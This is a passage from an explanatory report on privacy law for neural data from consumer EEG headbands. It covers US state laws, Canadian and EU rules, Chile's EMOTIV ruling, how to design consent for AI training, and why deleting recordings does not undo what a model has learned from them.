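These privacy laws mostly regulate personal data, and nearly all of them exclude de-identified data from that category. Magee and colleagues note that companies therefore often don't need consent to use de-identified data. The consent rules may then not apply to training AI on it.

Connecticut law treats data as de-identified only if nobody can reasonably link it to an identifiable person or that person's device, or use it to infer information about them, so removing names isn't enough. The company must also take reasonable measures to keep the data unlinkable, publicly commit not to re-identify it, and require the same of anyone who receives it. A company that never made the public commitment would fail this test even if it had carefully removed identifying information from its recordings. Colorado and California use similar tests.

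Connecticut separately defines "pseudonymous data" as personal data that can't be attributed to a specific person without additional information kept elsewhere. A recording labelled with a customer code fits this definition if the company has a table matching codes to names, so it remains personal data. If Interaxon's AI training set included the lasting labels from its research database and the company could match them to names, the set probably wasn't de-identified under Connecticut's definition.

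Colorado's legislators found that neural data "always contains sensitive information that may link the data" to a person. Taken literally, this would mean that no brainwave recording could be fully de-identified. Montana copied most of the sentence but left out "always". Legislative findings aren't rules, though a court might use Colorado's to interpret the law.

A company could reply that the legal test is whether someone can *reasonably* link the data to a person. That argument is fair for an outsider who has one short headband recording, but much weaker for a company that still has the original recordings in its customers' accounts.

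Montana's exemption covers de-identified *genetic* data that a company obtains from a third party for research. It doesn't mention neural data, so any company the law did cover would have a harder time avoiding the law by de-identifying that data.

### A plain case, step by step

Suppose a company sells a sleep headband throughout the United States. Customers accept its privacy policy and terms of use together when they set up the app. The policy promises sleep reports and allows the company to "improve our services". In August 2026, engineers copy customers' EEG recordings, delete the names and email addresses, keep a code for each customer and train a brain foundation model on the data. In November, the company adds a sentence about AI training to the policy on its website. Nobody outside the company receives the recordings.

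1. **Does HIPAA apply?** No. The customers bought the headband themselves, and the company isn't working for a hospital or insurer.
2. **Which state laws apply?** Connecticut's applies whatever the company's size. Colorado's and California's depend on the thresholds. Montana's doesn't apply unless the company also handles genetic data, and the Delaware and Vermont provisions weren't yet in force.
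3. **Is the training set de-identified?** Probably not, because the company can use the codes to find the customers. If it had destroyed the codes, made the public commitment and could no longer link the copies to the originals, Connecticut's consent rules wouldn't apply to the training.
4. **Did customers consent?** Not in Connecticut's sense, because they only accepted general terms. Colorado also requires an opt-in, if its law covers this use. In California, the company could start without asking, unless the training went beyond what customers would reasonably expect.
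5. **Is AI training a new purpose?** Connecticut compares it with what the company had disclosed and what customers could reasonably expect. A model that only improves sleep staging might pass as a way to "improve our services". A general-purpose model for drug companies probably wouldn't.
6. **Does an exception apply?** Connecticut's law doesn't restrict the internal use of data for research to "develop, improve or repair products, services or technology." The company would argue that this describes AI training exactly.
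7. **Does the November disclosure solve the problem?** No. When a company makes a retroactive material change to its policy or practices, Connecticut requires it to notify the affected customers and let them withdraw consent to new uses of old data. An unannounced sentence on a website does neither. Since the rule covers practices too, the duty arguably began in August, when the training started.
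8. **Could the FTC act?** Yes. It could allege that the company misled customers by omission, or that applying a new policy to old recordings was unfair.

The exception in step 6 is probably the company's best defence. Read broadly, it would let companies use sensitive data without consent for almost any product development, which would defeat much of the purpose of requiring consent. A court might therefore read it more narrowly, for example as covering work on the headband the customer bought but not a separate commercial model. Until a court or the attorney general settles the question, a company can reasonably argue that Connecticut's law allows the training. Vermont's law has a similar exception for product improvement.

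The rule in step 5 became stricter on October 1, 2026, when an amendment to Connecticut's law took effect, according to the law firm Benesch (2026). Connecticut had required consent only for a "material" new purpose that didn't fit the old ones, and the amendment removed the word "material."

Interaxon's timeline is more favourable to the company than the one in this example, because it announced its model in March 2025, about 16 months before Connecticut's neural-data rules took effect. Only Colorado's and California's neural-data laws were in force then, and Interaxon may have been too small for either to apply. Colorado's law covers old recordings that a company uses after the law took effect, but only if the company meets the law's threshold. For the original training, the FTC may be a bigger risk to Interaxon than any state neural-data law. Connecticut's rules could still apply to any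 new training on Connecticut customers' recordings since July 2026.

### What Congress and regulators have done

In April 2025, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey asked the FTC to investigate whether neurotechnology companies were breaking consumer protection law. According to ZME Science, they wanted the agency to make companies report how they use and share neural data, apply children's privacy rules to brain devices, and write standards for storage and consent. They also asked for limits on secondary uses such as training AI, about 18 months before the *Science* investigation came out.

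The same senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. It would direct the FTC to study how companies handle neural data and recommend rules, but it would not itself require headband makers to get consent. *Emerging U.S. Regulation of Neural Data* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Captain Compliance, reports that a federal bill that appears to be the MIND Act was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2026. There is no sign that it has advanced since. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

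Another federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, could weaken the state laws. EPIC warns in *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) that the act would prevent states from adopting stronger privacy protections than the federal ones. EPIC isn't neutral, since it campaigns for privacy and supported Delaware's bill, but a broad enough federal law could override state rules on neural data.

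Some state legislators have proposed letting people sue. Cooley (2026) list two Illinois bills that would allow private lawsuits over neural data, though most of the year's state bills relied on attorneys general. In California, companies, lawmakers and unions were arguing in August over how employers may use workers' brain data, as reported by Johnson (2026), in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*

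As of December 5, 2026, there was no public sign of a federal or state inquiry, lawsuit or bill in response to the *Science* investigation. This was weak evidence that none was coming, because the first reports had appeared less than a month earlier, regulators often investigate privately, and many state legislatures would not meet again until January.

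## What do Canada, Europe, Chile and international bodies require?

Canadian and European privacy law probably require a headband maker to get its customers' clear agreement before it trains AI on recordings it can trace to them. The duty remains if the company deletes the names but keeps the matching accounts. But Canada's federal privacy commissioner can't fine a company for ignoring this duty, and a bill in Parliament would let companies train on de-identified recordings without asking customers. Chile's Supreme Court ruled against EMOTIV in 2023 over one customer's recordings. UNESCO, an EU ethics group and the OECD have published advice on brain data since November 2025, but none of it binds companies.

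### Canada, where Interaxon is based

The main law for a Toronto company like Interaxon is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, or PIPEDA. Under section 6.1, consent is valid only if it is reasonable to expect that the person would understand "the nature, purpose and consequences" of what they are agreeing to.

The privacy policy didn't mention the AI training, so Muse users could not have learned about it there. Interaxon could reply that users had agreed to scientific research. PIPEDA also allows some scholarly research without consent, but only if asking people is impracticable and the organization tells the federal privacy commissioner beforehand. Interaxon already recruits volunteers through Muse Labs, so it would struggle to show that asking was impracticable.

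How clearly a company must ask for consent depends on how sensitive the data is. In February 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada added neural data to the list of generally sensitive information in its *Interpretation Bulletin*, according to *Beyond Classification*, an article from the Toronto law firm DWW. The bulletin isn't legally binding, and the change came almost a year after Interaxon announced its model.

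The reasoning behind the list is older, though. The bulletin cites a 2010 Federal Court case about a gym. How often a member visits is not very sensitive, so implied consent is usually enough, but what the member does there and how fit they are is more sensitive. By the same logic, how often someone meditates is fairly harmless information, but a recording of their brain while they meditate is sensitive.

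Interaxon's new privacy policy may not satisfy PIPEDA either. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Fair Information Principle 3*, companies must give people a choice about any use that isn't integral to the service. Reports of the new policy describe a disclosure but mention no way to refuse. Interaxon could argue that training is integral because the model now drives the headband's feedback, but Muse headbands gave feedback for more than ten years before the company announced the model.

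Enforcement of PIPEDA is weak. *Third Time's the Charm*, a guide to the proposed reform by the law firm Blakes, describes the commissioner as largely an ombudsman who can't order a company to comply. The commissioner can investigate, publish findings and ask the Federal Court for an order.

As of December 5, 2026, there was no public sign that any Canadian privacy commissioner had opened an investigation in response to *Science*. At a November 23 hearing on AI and pricing, the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, reminded a parliamentary committee that companies must obtain meaningful consent, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2026).

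### The bill that would allow training without consent

Blakes points out that PIPEDA doesn't define de-identified data or settle whether it is personal information. Canadian courts treat information as personal if there is a serious possibility that someone could use it to identify a person, alone or combined with other available information. That possibility is obvious when a company keeps the original recordings in named accounts.

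Quebec's private-sector privacy law addresses the question more directly, as does Bill C-36, which the federal government introduced in June 2026 to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. The Quebec law can apply to companies outside the province that serve people there.

| | PIPEDA (in force) | Quebec's law (in force) | Bill C-36 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to a new use of sensitive data | Generally express | Express, with some exceptions | Required, unless a "legitimate interest" outweighs any harm to the person |
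| Is de-identified data personal information? | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Can a company develop products with de-identified data without consent? | Unclear | Only if necessary for study or research | Yes, internally and with conditions |
| Maximum fine | None for missing consent | C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue |

Quebec has the strictest rules of the three on how to ask for consent. The CAI, the province's privacy regulator, lists eight criteria for valid consent. They require a company, among other things, to ask about each purpose and to keep a written request separate from other information. A single "I accept" button for a headband's entire terms would not meet these criteria. But a company that had removed users' names could argue that it didn't need consent, because training a model falls under the exception for research. No ruling appears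 to have settled whether that exception covers commercial product development.

Bill C-36 would let a company like Interaxon use de-identified recordings for internal research, analysis and development without asking anyone, which it doesn't clearly have permission to do today. The bill treats data as de-identified once nobody can directly identify the person, even if some risk of identification remains, so removing names and email addresses might be enough. Training a brain foundation model fits the permitted uses fairly well, although a company that sold the finished model to drug makers might have trouble calling the project internal.

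The bill's definition of sensitive information doesn't name neural data, but it includes health information and is open-ended, so a regulator could still treat brainwaves as sensitive.

The bill's fate depended on the autumn session of Parliament, according to *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026). Even if it passes, it may not take effect until about 2030, according to *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026).

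When a company is sold, Canada's PIPEDA also lets the seller pass on customers' data without their consent if the buyer agrees to protect it and keep to the original purposes. That exception doesn't apply when the deal's main purpose or result is acquiring personal information. Since Interaxon reportedly considers brain data its most valuable asset, a buyer might have to show that it wanted the headband business and not just the recordings.

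### When EU law treats EEG as health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to foreign companies of any size that sell to people in the EU. A company needs a legal ground for every use of personal data. For AI training, that ground can sometimes be the company's own "legitimate interests" rather than the customer's consent. But a company needs an additional justification to use data in the GDPR's especially sensitive "special categories". For a commercial headband maker, the obvious justification is the customer's explicit consent.

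The list doesn't name brainwaves. It includes biometric data, but only when a company uses it to uniquely identify someone. Researchers have shown that brainwaves can help identify people, but a headband that scores sleep doesn't use them that way. The wording leaves much the same gap as Colorado's phrase "for identification purposes".

Health data is the better fit. The GDPR defines it as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status, and Europe's courts and regulators have interpreted this broadly:

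- In 2015, EU data protection authorities advised that raw sensor data is health data if someone can use it, alone or with other data, to draw conclusions about a person's health.
- In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rules cover the whole set.
- In 2024, the same court ruled that an online order for non-prescription medicine from a pharmacy is health data, even though the customer may be buying it for somebody else.

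A full night of someone's EEG reveals more about their health than an order for cough syrup, so raw sleep recordings are probably health data, even if the maker calls its product a wellness device. A single focus score is less clearly health data. DWW reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also considers that neural data may fall into a special category. No EU court appears to have ruled on a consumer headband. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale*, by two researchers at Lund University in Sweden, places these products in a regulatory grey area.

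Under the GDPR, neither silence nor a pre-ticked box counts as explicit consent. Customers must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

Devices on the market seem to fall well short of this. The Open Knowledge Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for open technology, bought five consumer neurotechnology devices in 2026 and reviewed their apps and terms. All five bundled the permissions the product needed with much broader ones, and the consents included implicit agreement to uses such as AI training. One company said it might share data with insurers or the police. The foundation, which doesn't name the devices, chose them for a demonstration, so they aren't a representative sample.

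### When a recording stops being personal data in the EU

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. To decide whether data is anonymous, a company has to consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, including other datasets. EMOTIV's 2025 definition of EEG as "non-identifiable" would not by itself exempt the data from the GDPR.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice made it clearer that the test depends on who holds the data. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte without first telling the commenters. The court held that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. But the agency could still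 identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about the recipient when it collected their comments.

For headbands, the ruling would help an outside laboratory more than the maker. Suppose a company sends short four-electrode recordings, without customer codes, to a university that has no other EEG from the same people. The university could reasonably argue that the recordings are anonymous in its hands. The maker has the customer accounts, so the recordings would still be personal data when it shared them or trained its own model on them, and it would have to tell customers who receives their data.

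The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write a version of this test into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for a company that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if another company could. The EU's data protection authorities warned in February 2026 that this would narrow the definition of personal data and could weaken people's rights, according to a bulletin from the Canadian law firm Fasken (2026). The change would make little difference to headband makers that train their own models but would matter more to companies that buy de-identified recordings.

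The proposal would also allow some sensitive data in AI training without consent, but mainly data that gets in by accident and is hard to remove. A company that deliberately trains on EEG would have trouble using this exception. The proposal would also define scientific research to include work with a commercial aim. Fasken reports that the authorities welcomed a common definition. The proposed definition could strengthen the argument that building a brain foundation model is research, though the work would still have to meet ethical standards and aim to add to society's knowledge.

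By December 5, 2026, no European data protection authority had publicly announced an inquiry in response to *Science*. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR, plans to consult the public in early 2027 on guidance about brain data.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover a headband?

The EU's AI Act regulates systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, does not require that the data identify anyone, so EEG appears to qualify.

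Whether these rules cover a headband depends on what its software infers. The act's preamble gives happiness, anger and excitement as examples of emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Sleep staging and drowsiness alerts are therefore outside the rules. Stress and focus are borderline cases.

Since February 2025 the act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would cover an employer that gave staff headbands to detect frustration, but not one that monitored truck drivers for sleepiness. Under the Commission's guidelines, it also covers using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, which could be a serious problem for a company that sells focus headbands to schools.

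People may use such systems on themselves at home. The maker would still have to meet the act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, including testing and documentation. Those requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them.

The act does less about the practice that *Science* uncovered. It requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, which might otherwise have forced Interaxon to disclose its use of customers' recordings. But the Commission's guidelines generally reserve that label for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that turns brainwaves into sleep stages probably doesn't count. It also falls outside Connecticut's disclosure rule for large language models.

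### Girardi against Emotiv

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, then a senator, was one of the amendment's main sponsors. He later bought an Insight, a headset that EMOTIV markets for focus and meditation, and took the company to court as a test case.

According to Open Forum, Girardi found that accepting the terms gave EMOTIV a worldwide, irrevocable and perpetual license over the recordings. EMOTIV stored them in its cloud, and Girardi couldn't export them without a paid account.

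EMOTIV argued that Girardi had accepted its terms, and that anonymized recordings become statistical information that the company may use for research. An appeals court in Santiago rejected Girardi's claim, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in August 2023. It held that EMOTIV first needed express consent to use the data for scientific research. The court said that information collected for one purpose "cannot be used differently without its owner's knowledge and approval," in the translation that Open Forum quotes.

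The court's reasoning addresses de-identification more directly than most American state laws do. A company must hold a person's identifiable recording before it can remove the name, and the court looked at what the person had agreed to at that point. By the same reasoning, Interaxon's removal of names and email addresses would not have made up for the missing consent.

The court ordered EMOTIV to delete Girardi's data. Open Forum reports that the court also banned sales of the Insight in Chile until the company revised its privacy policies. Other accounts say the court instead told Chile's public health institute and customs service to make sure that sales of the device and the handling of its data complied with the law.

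The ruling's practical effect was small. Chilean judgments generally bind only the parties to the case, so EMOTIV didn't have to delete anyone else's recordings, and the headset stayed on sale in other countries. Nearly two years later, EMOTIV's 2025 policy still treated accepting a license as agreeing to the use of EEG data. The court also relied on a constitutional protection that few countries have. A general data protection law with a new enforcement agency was due to take effect in Chile on December 1, 2026, and may do more for ordinary customers than the ruling did.

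### International advice on consent and reuse

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. DWW describes it as the first global framework of its kind. In a recommendation, UNESCO asks governments to act but imposes no duties on companies.

The recommendation advises governments to strengthen consumer protection law and enforce transparent consent procedures for neurotechnology, and it encourages manufacturers to protect privacy by default. Its most distinctive advice is to protect any data that can be used to infer someone's mental state, even if it doesn't come from the nervous system. That would cover heart-rate data from a sleep ring, which several American neural-data laws leave out. DWW also lists a proposed ban on neurotechnology for "commercial, marketing or political applications".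 Taken literally, the ban would outlaw the Muse headband, so it presumably refers to manipulative uses.

A September 2026 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, deals more directly with the subject of the *Science* investigation. Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* covers the combined systems of devices, cloud services, models and business practices that companies use to collect brain data and reuse it to build AI. It argues that protecting each person's data is too narrow an approach, because these systems could infer people's mental states and influence them through continuous feedback.

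On this view, an opt-in from every user wouldn't be enough. Even if all 500,000 Muse members agreed to AI training, one company would still hold an enormous store of brain data and decide what to build with it. The concern about concentrated power is fair, but the group concedes that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed. A Muse headband provides continuous feedback, but helping someone meditate is very different from shaping their thoughts. The statement is advisory, so the Commission doesn't have to follow it.

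The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published its paper on neurodata governance in October 2026. LaCasse reports that it includes a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. Most were unsure how the law classifies their data and how the rules on privacy, medical devices and AI fit together. The paper recommends that governments clarify the classification and specify which company is responsible when data passes from one to another. It also recommends common standards and secure ways to share data, because the OECD wants to make some reuse easier and safer.

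Jared Genser, who co-wrote the 2024 review of 30 companies' policies, noticed that the 16 companies reported contact with medical-device regulators but almost none with data protection authorities. This may be partly because the sample included medical companies. Makers of wellness headbands may have had little contact with either kind of regulator.

The UN and the Council of Europe are also working on brain data. In an October 2026 report, the UN Secretary-General warned that courts could one day use recordings from gaming or wellness devices as evidence, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). A company's promise not to sell recordings wouldn't prevent this, because it would start with a court order.

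The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, has drafted guidelines on how its data protection treaty, Convention 108, applies to neural data. According to the draft, people may be re-identifiable even from anonymized recordings, and consent is difficult when the data reflects subconscious brain activity. The guidelines wouldn't bind companies, but the treaty binds the countries that have joined it, so their regulators would have a reason to follow the guidelines.

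## What would valid consent require, and can data be taken back out of a model?

To get valid consent to AI training, a company must ask for it separately, before training starts, and tell people that the model may end up in products nobody has planned yet. The timing matters because deleting a recording later does not change a model that has already learned from it. The surest way to remove someone's influence is to train the model again without their data. Faster methods exist but are hard to verify, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has become less willing to make companies delete models.

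### Is removing names enough?

A headband maker could reasonably argue for training on de-identified recordings without asking users. The risk to each person is low, the model may help patients, and scientists have long reused old recordings without going back to the people they recorded.

The training itself is largely low risk for owners. An owner who contributed 100 hours would account for only 0.2% of a 50,000-hour training set. The original recordings are a bigger danger, and the company keeps them on its servers whether or not it trains a model.

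Training does add the risk of membership inference, or working out whether a person's data was in a training set. A model tends to fill gaps slightly better in recordings it has trained on. An attacker who already has someone's recording can hide parts of it and measure the model's error in filling them. An unusually small error suggests the recording was in the set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Rahmani and Firouzi (2026) tested such attacks on models pretrained on heart recordings, including models that learned by filling gaps, as REVE does. They concluded that keeping the raw signals and labels private is not enough to hide who took part. Hanley and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated the attack on a brain foundation model. Researchers have demonstrated it on brain-scan models and simpler EEG models, however.

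What the attacker learns depends on the training set. Finding someone in a set of Muse recordings reveals that they used a Muse, while finding them in an epilepsy archive suggests that they may have epilepsy, which is far more sensitive. The argument that the risk is low is therefore stronger for a company that trains only on its customers' recordings than for one that adds hospital data.

People can also object to a use that carries little risk of exposing them. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research, and scientists also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. The tribe sued, and much of its complaint was about what the scientists had studied. Arizona State University settled in 2010.

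Hanley and colleagues give some promising examples of medical benefit. One brain-computer interface needed 16 hours of adjustment to each patient, which a foundation model might cut to minutes. After engineers fine-tuned the BrainWave model to detect seizures at a Czech hospital, it also detected them at the Mayo Clinic in the United States without further training. But BrainWave was trained partly on recordings from electrodes inside patients' heads, so its success is weak evidence of the medical value of headband recordings.

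The paper also suggests that a consumer headband with a foundation model could help diagnose Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease that affects about one person in a million each year. This seems optimistic, because even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each new case.

A company can also pursue these benefits with consent. If each doubling of headband data added about three-quarters of a point, as it did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model trained on data from only one customer in eight would score a little over two points lower than one trained on data from every customer.

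The better objection to opt-in is that people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Skewed data can be a serious problem. Hanley and colleagues cite a Parkinson's detector that was 81% accurate for men and 64% for women. But headband buyers are already unrepresentative, and a company could recruit volunteers to fill the gaps.

Scientists often reuse de-identified recordings without asking participants again, but those participants had usually agreed to take part in research, under wording that an ethics board had reviewed. Many gave broad consent, for example to "future research on health and disease". Some archives also make anyone who downloads the data promise not to re-identify people. A headband customer who taps "accept" to make the product work has not made a comparable decision.

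Research practice also developed when recordings had fewer uses. Seizure-detection software needed recordings labeled for seizures, so those recordings were mostly used in seizure research. Hanley and colleagues call this a "structural protection", and pretraining removes it. The company's appeal to established practice is therefore the weakest of its three arguments.

### What makes training different

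Customers who agree to general-purpose training can't picture the result, even roughly, as they can with a sleep report. Hanley and colleagues describe how university researchers might release a model for medical use, and a surveillance firm might then download it and build a product that tracks employees' stress. Neither the people in the recordings nor the researchers would have expected this.

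Customers also can't check what their recordings reveal. Unlike an email, which they can reread before sending, an EEG doesn't let them see their age in it, or whatever a better model might find there in ten years. Hanley and colleagues fear that people will feel less free even to think if they don't know which mental states software can detect. That fear is premature for a four-electrode headband, but customers still have good reason to want a say before a company keeps their recordings for a more capable model.

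Commercial gain doesn't by itself make training wrong, since companies also profit from using customer data to fix bugs, but it can change people's minds about contributing. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court held that a leukemia patient didn't own the cells that his doctor had turned into a valuable product. The court also held that the doctor had to disclose his financial interest before asking for consent. A headband maker could reasonably follow the same rule, even if its customers don't legally own their brainwaves.

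### The Duke proposals

The most detailed proposals for training data come from Hanley and colleagues, a Duke University team that includes the law professor Nita Farahany. They leave the hardest questions open but suggest safeguards that developers could adopt now.

| Subject | Main concern | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Models may leak training data or reveal unexpected traits | Test for leaks; limit access to a model when its risks are unclear |
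| Consent | People agreed to narrower uses, often under different terms | Name general-purpose training in new requests; review old terms; apply the strictest terms to mixed data |
| Bias | Recordings overrepresent some groups, and every product built on a model can inherit the errors | Document who is in the data; test each group separately; limit use where gaps remain |
| Benefit sharing | Companies profit from recordings that patients and public funders provided | State what the company gives back, such as cheaper access; avoid making individual payment the default |
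| Governance | Existing rules cover only parts of the process | Involve affected communities early; explain release decisions; set up lasting review bodies |

The consent safeguards would have made the most difference to Muse users, because Interaxon would have had to mention general-purpose training when it asked for consent. For old recordings, the paper tells developers to avoid data whose original terms didn't cover such training, unless they get further authorization or have "a robust justification". The second exception is too loose, because almost any company could argue that possible medical benefits justify using its old recordings.

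The strictest-terms rule is clearer, but it could lead companies to rely more on data from customers who accepted weaker terms. If one dataset in a mixture forbids commercial use, the company can't sell the model, so it could drop that dataset.

The team's caution about paying individuals is reasonable, because payment could push poorer people to sell recordings they would rather keep private. But a company that pays nobody keeps all the profit. Hanley and colleagues suggest benefits for the communities and institutions the data came from, such as shared infrastructure or lower prices in poorer places. That works better for a hospital archive than for headband customers, who have no institution to receive benefits for them.

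### Governing by use

The American neural-data laws cover data based on its origin in the nervous system. In *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (The Transmitter, 2026), José M. Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that rules should be based on how the data is used. Muñoz contributed to a brief supporting Guido Girardi in the Chilean case against EMOTIV, so he is not arguing for weaker rules on the industry's behalf. He is partly concerned about scientists, who face different definitions of neural data in different states when they collect and share recordings. He argues that rules based on use would protect both basic researchers and the people whose data they study.

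In a related proposal, the World Economic Forum (2025) would base protection on how sensitive an inference is and on its context. An employer that estimated workers' stress would then face the same limits whether it used headbands or heart-rate watches.

This approach is hard to apply to AI training because a pretrained model has no settled use. If the rules covered only final products, Interaxon could have trained on everyone's recordings without asking, and users would have had to trust regulators to track every adapted copy of the model. If training a commercial general-purpose model counts as a use, a rule could require consent for it without applying to a university sleep study. Limits on later uses would then protect people from products that no consent request could have described.

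### What a consent screen would have to say

Hanley and colleagues want new requests to disclose general-purpose training, reuse in other fields, and later applications that may be unknown, commercial and non-medical. A headband maker would also have to explain what happens when someone changes their mind. A short version could read:

> **May we use your brain recordings to train AI?** We would train a general-purpose model on the raw EEG from your past and future sessions. We would remove your name and email address, but someone might still be able to trace a recording to you. We plan to use the model to improve sleep reports and to sell drug companies access to it. Others may adapt it for uses we can't predict. The model may be able to estimate things you haven't told us, such as your age or signs of illness. We will not allow employers, insurers or police to use it. If you say yes, you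 can change your mind later. We will then leave your recordings out of new models, but existing models will keep what they have learned from them until we replace them. Your headband will work the same whether you say yes or no. If another company buys us, your choice will still apply.

The consent screen needs "yes" and "no" buttons of equal size, with neither selected in advance. If it can, the company should ask about past and future sessions separately, since someone may be happy to share a recording of tonight's sleep but not recordings from the months after a bereavement.

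Hanley and colleagues question whether consent to unknown uses can ever be informed. Such consent can't be fully informed, but people can knowingly accept some uncertainty if they know its limits. The promise about employers, insurers and police sets such a limit, so it helps the customer more than a longer list of possible applications would. The promise would also need to be in the contract of anyone who received the model.

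### Broad, dynamic and per-use consent

| Type | How it works | Problem for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | One decision covers future research that nobody has specified yet | People may not expect a commercial general-purpose model |
| Dynamic | People follow the uses of their data online and change their choices over time | A changed choice doesn't alter a model that already exists |
| Per-use | People decide separately about each purpose or recipient | Pretraining comes before most of the purposes are known |

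Broad consent suits a hospital archive that can no longer reach its patients. A headband maker has little need for it, because it can easily ask customers for consent again through the app already on their phones.

Per-use consent gives people the clearest choice. *State of Mind* (Risk Management Magazine, 2026) reports that state laws on neural data often require separate consent for each purpose and each third party. But if a company adapted one model for 30 tasks and asked about each, many customers would stop reading the requests. And if a customer refused the thirtieth use, their recordings would already have shaped the underlying model.

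The best approach is probably for the company to ask once, explicitly, for consent to general-purpose training, then offer dynamic consent settings in the app and ask again before going beyond the limits it promised. This gives people a real choice before pretraining and keeps the number of requests manageable.

No form of consent works well when people can't safely refuse. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) notes UNESCO's warning that unequal power at work and in commerce can undermine consent. An employee whose manager hands out headbands may feel obliged to agree. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) proposes giving communities more ways to govern neural data together. For example, a panel of headband owners could decide who may license a model. The panel would have more bargaining power than one customer,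 but it could also outvote people who object.

### Why deleting a recording doesn't undo training

A simple average illustrates exact removal. Suppose a company records the peak alpha frequency of four people as 9, 10, 10 and 11 Hz and stores the average, 10 Hz. If it then deletes the fourth person's recording, the stored average is still 10 Hz. To remove that person's influence, the company has to subtract their value and recalculate: (40 − 11) ÷ 3 ≈ 9.67 Hz.

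A neural network has no such simple subtraction. In its basic form, each training step changes the parameters like this:

θ_new = θ_old − η × g

- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters.
- g is the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change the error on the current recordings.
- η (eta) sets the size of the step.

Each training step changes the model's parameters, and the next gradient depends on those changed parameters. One person's recording therefore affects how the model learns from every recording used after it, so the company can't remove that influence just by subtracting that person's steps at the end.

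This leaves a gap in rules that require only deletion. An Illinois bill described in Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) would make companies delete neural data within a set time after someone withdraws consent, but a model's parameters may not count as neural data. The deletion order Girardi won in Chile may have had the same gap. Girardi told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that EMOTIV had used the recordings to train an algorithm. The order covered all stored information linked to Girardi's use of the headset, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, but it is unclear whether that included anything an algorithm had learned.

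### Training again without the person

Retraining a model from scratch without a person's data gives the result that deletion should give, so researchers judge quicker methods against it. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), a study of software that estimates how engaged people are, compares a model from which certain people's data has supposedly been removed with an "oracle", the same type of model retrained without that data.

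Bradbury's warning that removal is "extremely difficult" is fair if the data must be removed quickly, but Interaxon has already trained its model at least once and could retrain it without the withdrawn data. The main obstacle is the number of requests. If 1% of its claimed 500,000 members withdrew each year, about 14 would leave every day, and no company would retrain daily. Interaxon could instead leave out all the withdrawn data when it trains a new version, perhaps once or twice a year. Companies replace their models anyway, so the extra cost might be small.

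Engineers sometimes divide the training data into groups, train a separate model on each and combine the answers. If one person leaves, they retrain only the model that used that person's data. With 20 groups and 14 random withdrawals a day, however, about half the models would need retraining every day. Each model would also learn from only a twentieth of the recordings, which could make it less accurate.

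When someone withdraws, the company has to replace every product it built on the old model, and it can't recall copies that outsiders have downloaded. It also has to know which recordings are that person's. Destroying every link between accounts and training data protects customers' privacy better, but might leave the company unable to honour a later withdrawal. A company that plans to do this should say so on the consent screen.

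### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is an alternative to fully retraining a model without particular data. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes its goal as eliminating that data's influence while keeping the model useful on the remaining data.

One established method, for simple models, makes a single correction called a Newton step:

θ_new = θ + H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the gradient of the error on the departing person's data, and H, the Hessian, is the rate at which the gradient for everyone else changes as the parameters change. In the alpha example, if each person's error is half the squared difference between their value and the average, g is 10 − 11 = −1 and H is 3, one for each remaining person. The new average is 10 − 1/3 = 9.67 Hz, exactly what recalculating gave.

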